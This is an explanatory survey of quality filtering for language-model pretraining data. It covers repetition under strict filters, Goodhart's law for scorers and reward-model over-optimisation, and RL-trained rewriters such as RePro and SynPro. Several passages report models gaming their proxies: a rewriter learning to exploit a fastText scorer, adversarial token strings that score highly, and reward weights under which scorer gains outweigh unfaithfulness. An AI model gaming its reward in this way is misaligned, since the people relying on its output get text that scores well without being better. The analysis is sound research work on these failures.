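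The balance changes when the filtered set gets very small. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of high-scoring and ordinary pages. They took the high-scoring pages from the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a pool ranked by the DCLM classifier. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so training on 30 billion tokens repeats it about 115 times even if it makes up just a tenth of the mixture.

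In runs of up to about five billion tokens, the top 5% gave the lowest loss. In longer runs the top 10% did better, and by 30 billion tokens the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. To check the role of repetition, Sedova and colleagues kept the cutoff at 1% but used larger pools, which gave them up to ten times as much text of equally high score. These larger sets could make up more of the mixture before the models began to overfit, memorising the repeated text and getting worse at predicting new text. Repetition may not explain the whole gap between the cutoffs, because Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the classifier's own trusted text, and Nait Saada and colleagues had found that strict filters can raise this kind of loss without repetition.

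Another drawback of a cutoff is that it treats every document above it alike. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes repeating higher-scoring documents more often. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, this beat a simple cutoff at every level of repetition when both methods repeated data by the same amount overall.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge the use of filtering when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often for many passes, and compared the best results regardless of how much compute they took. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions. For a model of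 15 million parameters, it never gave a lower loss than most of them.

The full DCLM filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so repetition could easily have explained the result. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran the filter on more of the crawl until it had kept 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still did better. They also found that adding web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to several times the size of the original sample, slightly improved models of 330 million parameters.

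These results are based mainly on loss, and Wettig and colleagues found that filtering can raise a model's loss while improving its test scores. On three easy benchmarks, Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern, but with far more noise. They project that DCLM's full 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake a filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing runs. The filtered version in that projection is RefinedWeb, which uses simple rules rather than a quality scorer and keeps 13% of the text. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

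### Discarding 90% of a crawl

Developers of large models face a milder version of the same shortage. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters keep only about a tenth of their data, and *Nemotron-CC*, an Nvidia study (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 80% of what they keep is near-duplicates. It estimates that DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens contain one trillion distinct ones, and FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion contain 0.2 trillion.

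Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and Reflection used 23.8 trillion for the model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If 7.2 trillion tokens of a long training run came from DCLM, each distinct passage would appear about seven times on average, compared with 36 times if they came from FineWeb-Edu.

Su and colleagues compared cutoffs of 3 and 2 for the FineWeb-Edu scorer by training eight-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens, 73% of them from the filtered crawl. The lower cutoff keeps more than five times as much distinct text. Both models averaged 53.2% over ten tasks, but the model trained with the stricter cutoff scored higher on the harder part of the ARC science test (48.0% vs. 44.7%) and lower on HellaSwag (70.7% vs. 75.4%).

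Su and colleagues combined three scorers to get more good text without simply lowering a cutoff. Each scorer placed every document in one of twenty bands, and the document received the highest of its three bands, so one high rating was enough to place it in a high band. They combined scorers because scorers often disagree. Among pages that either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM scorer rated as high quality, only 10% were rated that way by both. On a sample of the crawl, the combination labelled 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 8% for FineWeb-Edu and 11% for DCLM. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4%, slightly above the 59.0% and 58.4% for the two single scorers.

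A strict filter with one scorer therefore throws away many pages that are about as useful as those it keeps. Some of the larger selections' advantage may come from less repetition, though, since the smaller ones probably had to be repeated more to supply the same number of training tokens.

The finished collection, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens from the web and another 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rewriting web pages. In training runs of one trillion tokens, it did about as well as DCLM, averaging 57.8% against 57.0%. A stricter selection of 1.1 trillion tokens from the same collection averaged 60.1%, so stricter filtering still helped in a short training run.

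Su and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of which came from a weighted version of Nemotron-CC. The model averaged 64.7% and scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 64.2% and 65.3% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. This shows that the larger collection can support a long training run, but not how much a stricter filter would have lowered the scores, because Su and colleagues did not train a model for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM or on their own strict selection.

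## Why does a score stop tracking quality under pressure?

Strict filters sometimes make training data worse, and one possible cause is that the highest scores contain the most error. A simple model shows how error builds up at the top:

score = quality + error.

Suppose that a page's score is the sum of its quality and the scorer's error, and that the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A page that scores 2 may be a very good page that the scorer judged correctly, or an average page with an error of 2 in its favour. On average, half of that score is quality and half is error, so the page's expected quality is 1.

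In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the general formula. If quality and error both average zero, a text with score s has an expected quality of

s × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error)),

where V is the variance. With a more accurate scorer, whose errors had a quarter of the variance of quality, a page scoring 2 would have an expected quality of 1.6.

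The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. The table gives the averages for the pages that pass a filter when quality and error have equal variance.

| Share of pages kept | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 |

At every filter setting, the selected pages are only half as good as their scores indicate. But each stricter filter still selects better pages than the one before.

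### When large errors are common

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much this difference matters. In one of its cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed.

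Suppose the cutoff is a score of 3. A page of quality 1 passes if its error is at least 2, and a page of quality 0 passes if its error is at least 3. In a power law with an exponent of 3.5, the average error above a given limit is 5/3 of that limit. Passing pages of quality 1 therefore have an average error of 3.33 and an average score of 4.33. Passing pages of quality 0 have an average error of 5 and an average score of 5, so among the pages that pass, a higher score goes with lower quality.

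El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further selection neither helps nor harms. As the filter in their example gets stricter, average quality rises, then drops sharply towards 0.5, the average for unfiltered pages. It can't go below 0.5, because when the error is independent of quality, a better page is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. A filter can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected quality of the selected items falls without limit. A scorer that occasionally gave enormous scores only to keyword-stuffed junk would have errors of this kind.

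They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, derived from cases in which quality has an upper limit. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, a filter should keep at least about half the pages, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Nearly every quality filter in use is stricter than this rule allows. When quality also follows a power law, however, the harm in their example begins only when the filter keeps about one item in four million. Filters that keep a tenth of the web or less do improve models, which suggests that the scorers' errors are not heavy-tailed enough to dominate at those cutoffs.

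Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for hard cutoffs. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to its starting value as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing. Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without that assumption.

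To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a model that rates chatbot answers, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, although the test didn't measure the errors directly.

Many data scorers have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for DCLM's classifier. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. A bound doesn't protect a filter, because a filter uses only the ranking. Squeezing the scores into a narrower range without changing their order leaves the same pages in the top 1%.

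### Was Gao right about the cause?

Gao attributed the decline under strict filtering to "regressional" Goodhart. The term comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. In the regressional case, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Their simple model of this is the one above, in which the proxy equals quality plus a normally distributed error.

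That model can't produce a decline, because in it expected quality always rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton make this point about their own experiments, in which true reward rose and then fell. They conclude that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or another kind of failure caused the decline. The same reasoning applies to Gao's earlier filtering result, so the label fits only if the classifier's errors are heavy-tailed.

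Gao's evidence suggests that the filter's errors depended on the kind of page, because the filter removed book-like and biomedical text disproportionately. If the errors were independent noise, they would be as likely to raise the score of a good chapter of a novel as that of a good news article.

A loss of variety may also contribute. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) compares selections of 100 billion to 900 billion top-scoring tokens and finds that a broader selection can give better test results. The top-scoring texts were also more similar to one another, measured by embedding distance, and the paper attributes the weaker results of narrower selections to this lack of variety.

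### Failures at the extremes and failures through editing

Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind of failure extremal. It occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The FineWeb-Edu scorer, for example, is a linear regression fitted to web pages. On ordinary pages, more school vocabulary may well go with better teaching, and a straight line may describe the relationship adequately. The same line would also give a high score to a page of nothing but school vocabulary, which teaches nothing.

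Causal failure requires someone to change the text. An encyclopaedic tone and careful facts often occur together because the same editors produce both, so giving a page that tone doesn't make its facts more careful. The tea review that passed FineWeb-Edu's filter after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia is an example, at least to the extent that the new style didn't make it better training text. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the pupils anything.

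In the adversarial case, someone with different goals causes the change. A company that wanted language models to recommend its vitamins could write its advertisements as biology lessons to get them past the filter. Incentives can also create this conflict. If a developer paid contractors for every page scoring above 3, some would work out the easiest way to score above 3. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

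A filter by itself only selects text, so it is subject to regressional and extremal failures but not causal ones, while a rewriter is subject to all three because it edits text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use "adversarial" only for a model that actively manipulates its proxy, and in 2022 they considered their models too weak to do this. But a rewriter can game a scorer without being adversarial in this sense, and at least one has learned to game a fastText scorer.

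### Comparing the pressure from filters and generators

KL divergence measures the pressure from filters and generators on the same scale. A filter that keeps the top fraction k of a collection has a divergence of ln(1/k) from the original collection, which is 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. Gao's strictest filter discarded 93% of documents. Its divergence was below the 2.7 nats of a strict cutoff at that rate, because its random threshold let some low-scoring pages through. So the decline Gao found began at less pressure than a top-1% filter applies.

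The simplest way to put pressure on a generator is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its cost is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 100 drafts this gives 3.6 nats, one nat less than a top-1% filter, because 37% of the time the best of 100 drafts is not in the top 1% of what the model could have written. Matching a top-10% filter takes about 26 drafts, and matching a top-1% filter takes about 270.

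Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not the exact value, as earlier papers had assumed. It is nearly exact if the model is very unlikely to write the same draft twice. But if a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. A coarse scorer can limit the divergence in a similar way. If half of a rewriter's drafts got DataMan's top rating of 5 and the developer broke ties at random, the divergence would be at most 0.69 nats even with best-of-1,000.

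Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original distribution than filtering can, because it doesn't depend on a good text turning up by chance. The strictest possible filter on DCLM's 200 billion documents would keep a single page. That is a shift of only 26 nats, and the page is still one that somebody put on the web. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to write each text. Each round of training starts from an already altered model, so a trick that was rare in the first round can be common by the tenth and can then combine with other tricks. The rewriter can eventually produce texts that no crawl contains and that the original model would never have written.

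Kwa and colleagues searched directly for strings of tokens that Starling would rate highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so Llama would need around 10⁵⁸² attempts to write it by chance. The string was a poor exploit, because using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists two common explanations for over-optimisation. One is that during reinforcement learning, the reward model constantly has to score new text that may be unlike its training data, and it may rate poor answers highly. The other is that the reward model learned misleading correlations in the first place.

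Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence (measured in nats) than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A model can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor true quality, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect. When they plotted true reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

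### The rise and fall of the true reward

The same 2022 experiments provide the standard measurements of over-optimisation. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter stand-in for the true goal, labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

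One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten drafts, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 drafts, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and among 30,000 drafts the top answer was a reasonable one about potholes. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of drafts increased.

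Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve to each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats.

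| KL divergence (nats) | Approximate number of drafts | Gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

In this example, three quarters of the possible gain comes from the first six drafts. A developer who used 22,000 drafts would do no better than one who used six. The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning. It falls at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from 7 nats to about 400.

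Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 drafts, or 6 nats of KL divergence, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, or 10 nats. They interpret the gap between the proxy's rise and α as regressional failure and β as mostly extremal failure. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training labels also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out with better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

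Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Some runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. A developer who replaced a quality scorer with pairs of better and worse rewrites should therefore expect the same problem.

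The 2022 curves take the proxy as given and leave open how much pressure it can bear. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias connect this to the amount of data behind the proxy. They prove that if the proxy learned from M comparisons and the KL budget is K, the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Once the pressure K exceeds ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more pressure doesn't help, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify even better answers. A sensible limit on K therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

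Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, which fitted much better than M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxies, plain ln M fitted about as well. They applied pressure only by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the model.

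### Does the same curve hold for training data?

The arithmetic of selection is the same for web pages as for chatbot answers, and so is the danger of pushing a scorer beyond the texts it learned from. But the coefficients fitted for chatbot answers don't carry over to web pages, and the number of ratings a scorer learned from can't be used to work out how much selection pressure is safe. The FineWeb-Edu scorer learned from more than eleven times as many rated documents as DataMan did. It could bear about 2.4 nats more pressure if the logarithmic rule held for ratings, but that rule is about comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

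The larger difference is that a gold reward model rates each answer separately, whereas the value of a training text depends on the rest of the dataset. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) writes the goal of a data generator as Φ(A(D)), where D is the whole generated dataset, A is the procedure that trains a model on it, and Φ is a measurement of that model. Each dataset yields only one measurement, so using it directly as a reward could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper instead rewards each text by its data influence, which in theory leads to nearly the same updates if the influence estimates are exact.

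Performance can fall because the training data becomes less varied, even if the scorer rates every text perfectly. A rise and then a fall in performance is therefore weaker evidence of gaming for training data than for chatbot answers.

The goal also depends on which model will train on the data. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered crawl overtook the filtered versions only with enough compute. So a filter could be too strict for one model and about right for another, even though the data's scores are the same for both.

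In small datasets, data that a judge rates more highly can also fail to produce a better model. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) tests four methods of selecting synthetic examples for tasks in African languages, with 64 examples in each selection. All four methods raised the judge's ratings of quality and label accuracy. Only AlpaGasus improved the trained model, raising its F1 score by 0.036, while the other three produced worse models than naive selection did. With so few examples, some of these differences may be noise.

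No one seems to have published a full over-optimisation curve for a data scorer, with KL divergence on one axis and downstream performance on the other. Mizrahi and colleagues came closest by comparing cutoffs from the top 3% to no filter, which correspond to pressures from 3.5 nats down to zero. Their formula implies that the best pressure falls by about 0.6 nats for every tenfold increase in training compute, so performance with the same scorer peaks at a different pressure for each training budget. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, the peak depended mainly on the proxy and hardly at all on the size of the language model.

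Measuring such a curve for a rewriter would require training a separate model on the rewriter's output at each of several levels of KL divergence. At DCLM's smallest standard size, training six such models would take about 160 hours in total on one H100, compared with the 6,000 hours spent scoring FineWeb.

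## How does a quality scorer become the reward for a model that writes training data?

A filter like DCLM's discards nine tenths of the pages it ranks, and good new pages are getting scarce. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 forecast that developers will use up the internet's public text between 2026 and 2032. The discarded pages could provide more training data, since many contain useful information in bad prose or between menus and advertisements, and a language model can rewrite them.

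Nguyen and colleagues' method, ReWire, prompts Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to treat a web page as a draft, work out its purpose, plan an improvement and write a better version. A fastText classifier then keeps the top 10% of the rewrites. On DCLM's core tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 when trained on equal amounts of top-scoring web pages and rewrites, and 42.0 when trained on the web pages alone. About 82% of the added rewrites came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded.

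ReWire takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues report that generating 100 billion tokens takes about 88,000 hours on H100 processors, and the filter then discards most of the output. ReWire can also distort its sources, because the prompt lets Llama fill gaps with information it learned in training. One source page was gibberish stuffed with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama rewrote it as a guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, none of which the page described. Such additions did no obvious harm when the rewrites were used as training data. Adding the rewrites raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. But because the guide's content came from Llama rather than the page, it can pass on Llama's errors.

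Yu and Xiong released RePro in October 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. RePro addresses both problems by training a much smaller rewriter with a quality scorer as part of the reward.

### The reward formula

The rewriter starts as an instruction-following model, either OLMo2-1B-Instruct (one billion parameters) or Qwen3-4B (four billion). Yu and Xiong prompt it to delete menus, advertisements and footers, preserve everything meaningful, and add no claims. They trained it on 41,000 web pages with an overall DataMan score below 5. They left out pages that scored 5 because no rewrite could raise the score.

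The rewriter produces eight versions of each page, and each version gets a reward with four parts. The first is the score gap:

quality = DataMan(rewrite) − DataMan(source).

The other three are faithfulness rewards, each worth 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails:

- **Meaning:** the rewrite's BERTScore against the source is at least 0.65. BERTScore uses a small language model to match the words of two texts by meaning. About two thirds of the rewrites that Yu and Xiong got from prompting alone reached this value.
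- **Structure:** Qwen3-4B judges that the rewrite has kept the source's formatting, so that a bulleted list is still a bulleted list. Its instructions tell it to ignore the meaning.
- **Length:** the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source. There is no lower limit.

The total reward is

r = 3 × quality + meaning + structure + length.

Suppose a page on bicycle repair has 400 tokens and a DataMan score of 3. One rewrite corrects the grammar, keeps the numbered steps and scores 4. Its BERTScore is 0.72, but it has 520 tokens, and the limit is 500. Its reward is

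3 × (4 − 3) + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5.

An exact copy of the page would get 3, all of it for faithfulness. A rewrite that failed all three faithfulness tests would also get 3 if it gained one point from DataMan, and 6 if it gained two. A completely faithful rewrite that gained one point would also get 6. With these weights, a large enough rise in the DataMan score can offset any amount of unfaithfulness.

### The GRPO update

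GRPO turns each reward into an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

over the group of eight. Suppose the other seven rewrites get 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 0. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the overlong rewrite has an advantage of 0.5. The rewrites with a reward of 6 have an advantage of 1, and those with a reward of 3 have −0.5. Training therefore makes plain copying less likely, even though a copy is perfectly faithful, because other versions of the page did better.

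For each rewrite, the update tries to increase

min(P × A, clip(P, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.005 × KL.

P is the rewrite's probability under the new rewriter divided by its probability under the old one. Yu and Xiong's formula uses the untrained model as the old rewriter, whereas GRPO normally uses the rewriter as it was just before the update. Clipping replaces any P above 1.2 with 1.2 and any P below 0.8 with 0.8. Once a good rewrite has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit, which limits how much a single update can change the rewriter.

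The last term penalises KL divergence from the untrained model. Ten nats of divergence, more than twice what a top-1% filter produces, lower the reward by only 0.05, a tenth of what the overlong rewrite contributes.

Training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's rewrites that received DataMan's top rating from 25% to 60%. Only 20% of the source pages received that rating. The rewrites' average BERTScore also rose, from 0.69 to 0.75.

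### From rewrites to a training set

The trained rewriter then processes 72 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, the collection that DCLM's quality filter takes as input. Yu and Xiong rank the source pages and the rewrites separately with DCLM's fastText classifier. The final training set combines the top tenth of the source pages (7.2 billion tokens) with an equal number of tokens from the highest-scoring rewrites.

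Using a second scorer makes gaming harder, because text that exploits a weakness in DataMan must also pass fastText to reach the training data. The protection is incomplete if both scorers share a weakness, such as overrating text written in the style of Wikipedia.

RePro's rewrites scored much higher than the source pages on the second scorer, fastText. The cutoff for the top tenth was 0.2 for rewrites and 0.018 for source pages. Nearly two thirds of the rewrites in the top tenth came from pages that had missed the source-page cutoff.

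One of Yu and Xiong's examples is a web page with a job interview question about shifting the hexadecimal number 0xFF two places to the right. The page already had the correct answer and a rough explanation. The rewrite removed an invitation to sign in, labelled the question and the answer, and put the explanation into full sentences. The page's fastText score rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th. The rewrite is easier to read but contains almost no new information, so most of the increase must come from presentation.

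### Results

Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. For models of 2.8 billion parameters, they doubled the pool and trained on 55.9 billion tokens. They compared RePro with ReWire, WRAP and ProX. WRAP prompts a seven-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, and ProX uses a small model to select edits such as deletions. The table gives average scores on 22 core tasks, on DCLM's scale.

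| Training data | 400M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% of source pages | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| Top 20% of source pages | 18.9 | 27.1 | not tested |
| Top 10% plus WRAP | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Top 10% plus ProX | 19.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Top 10% plus ReWire | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Top 10% plus RePro (1B rewriter) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| Top 10% plus RePro (4B rewriter) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 36.3 |

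RePro did best at every size, with more than twice the gain of any other method. The one-billion-parameter rewriter was about as good as the larger one. Less repetition can't explain the gain. The mixed sets contain twice as many distinct tokens as the first row, but so does the top 20% of source pages, which gave worse results. At 1.4 billion parameters, RePro also beat source pages filtered from a pool four times as large.

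The gain was 2.8 points for the smallest model but only about 1.3 for the two larger ones. It may not keep shrinking, since training the largest models 50% longer widened RePro's lead to 1.7 points. Yu and Xiong measured how much results vary only for the source-page baseline at 400 million parameters, not for RePro or larger models. Across three random samples of the pool, the baseline's scores varied by less than 0.1, far less than RePro's gain.

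The comparison with ReWire is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Yu and Xiong used ReWire's published rewrites, which came from different source pages than RePro's. When they gave Qwen3-4B the ReWire prompt and the same source pages as RePro, RePro still scored higher, 21.7 to 19.9. The ratio of source pages to rewrites also matters. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments with three-billion-parameter models, a 1:1 mix raised the score only from 36.2 to 36.4, while a mix of 60% source pages and 40% rewrites raised it to 37.5. That gain of 1.3 points is the same as RePro's at a similar size, though the two groups' training setups differ.

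RePro's advantage in cost is much larger. The table gives H100 hours for rewriting 72 billion tokens.

| Method | Training the rewriter | Rewriting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RePro (1B rewriter) | 29 | 698 | 727 |
| RePro (4B rewriter) | 192 | 1,536 | 1,728 |
| WRAP | none | 2,095 | 2,095 |
| ReWire | none | 63,360 | 63,360 |

The ReWire figure is Nguyen and colleagues' rate applied to 72 billion tokens. It is 87 times the total for the smaller RePro rewriter.

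Training that rewriter took about as long as training DCLM's smallest standard model once. Rewarding it with downstream performance instead would require training such a model for each of 328,000 rewrites (eight for each of 41,000 pages), taking more than eight million H100 hours. A single page would also change a model's performance too little to measure.

Yu and Xiong also tested whether using the rewriting compute for longer training would bring the same benefit. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on source pages for four times as many tokens, and it scored 27.9, against RePro's 29.7. They call this the strongest possible baseline, but a longer run on better pages might have come closer to RePro. The long run used the top 40% of the pool, while their ordinary baseline used the top 10% and scored 28.6 with a quarter of the training.

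### Updating the rewriter as training stalls

RePro trains its rewriter once, before pretraining begins. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, May 2026) describes SynPro, which retrains the rewriter each time the language model stops improving. SynPro is meant for a small supply of good pages, taken from DCLM-Baseline, whereas RePro starts with plenty of mediocre ones. A 400-million-parameter model got 0.8 billion tokens of source text, a tenth of what a standard scaling rule recommends for its size.

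SynPro has two rewriters, both built from OLMo2-1B-Instruct. One rephrases a page, as in RePro, and the other turns it into questions and answers. At first, the rewriters are trained only on quality and faithfulness. They then rewrite every source page, and the language model starts pretraining on the pages and rewrites together.

After each pass through the data, Yu and Xiong measure the model's loss on FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. Pretraining pauses when the loss is no lower than the best of the previous two passes. The rewriters then get more GRPO training, with a reward that now depends on the stalled model:

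r = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence.

Quality is the rewrite's absolute DataMan score, and influence estimates how useful the text would be to the stalled model. For rephrased pages, a rewrite earns a single faithfulness point only if it passes all three of RePro's tests. The updated rewriters process the source pages again, and pretraining resumes with the new rewrites added to the old ones. The loop ends when a full round fails to lower the loss on FLAN, which took three rounds in the experiments.

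The table gives average accuracy on nine tests. Each method's models trained until they stopped improving. The models in the last column instead trained on fresh web text, with no repetition, for as many tokens as SynPro's models.

| Model size | Source tokens | Repeating the source | RePro | SynPro | Fresh text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400M | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 47.9% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
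| 1.1B | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 53.2% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2B | 4 billion | 54.5% | not tested | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Yu and Xiong also convert these results into effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same accuracy in a single pass. SynPro got 5.2 times as many effective tokens from the source text as repetition did at 400 million parameters, and 3.4 times as many at two billion.

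Surprisingly, rewrites of 2.2 billion tokens could help a model more on average than 57 billion tokens of fresh text, but the advantage didn't hold on every test. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh text on four tests and lost on five. Its largest lead was on CommonsenseQA, a set of short questions (45.9% vs. 40.6%), and its largest deficit was on HellaSwag (49.2% vs. 52.6%). Pages rewritten as questions and answers probably help most on tests with a similar format. SynPro also had a lower loss than the model trained on repeated text on ordinary web pages that neither had seen, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain all of its gains.

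SynPro's whole run at 400 million parameters took 221 H100 hours, including 59 to train and run the rewriters. At the same rate, the repetition run would have taken about 37 hours. Most of the difference is additional pretraining, which would not have helped the repetition run because that run had already stopped improving.

### Using a scorer without training the writer

A developer can use a scorer much more simply by prompting a model to write many texts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. ReWire uses this generate-then-filter method, which leaves the model unchanged.

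Yu and Xiong tested how much reinforcement learning adds to RePro by having the untrained Qwen3-4B rewrite the pool with the same prompt and filtering its output with the same fastText classifier. A 400-million-parameter model trained on the resulting mix scored 19.8, compared with 19.0 for source pages alone and 21.7 for RePro. Prompting and filtering therefore produced about a third of the gain, and reinforcement learning produced the rest. Describing the reward's criteria in the prompt raised the score only to 19.9. In SynPro, prompting the untrained rewriters closed 39% of the gap between repeated and fresh text, while the full method closed 79%.

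A closer comparison would have the untrained model write eight versions of every page and keep the one with the highest reward. Yu and Xiong's ablations don't include it. This would take about 12,000 H100 hours with the four-billion-parameter model, seven times RePro's total but a fifth of ReWire's. The KL divergence of the selected drafts from the untrained model could never exceed 1.2 nats. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell whether RePro's gain requires training the model or only choosing better among its drafts.

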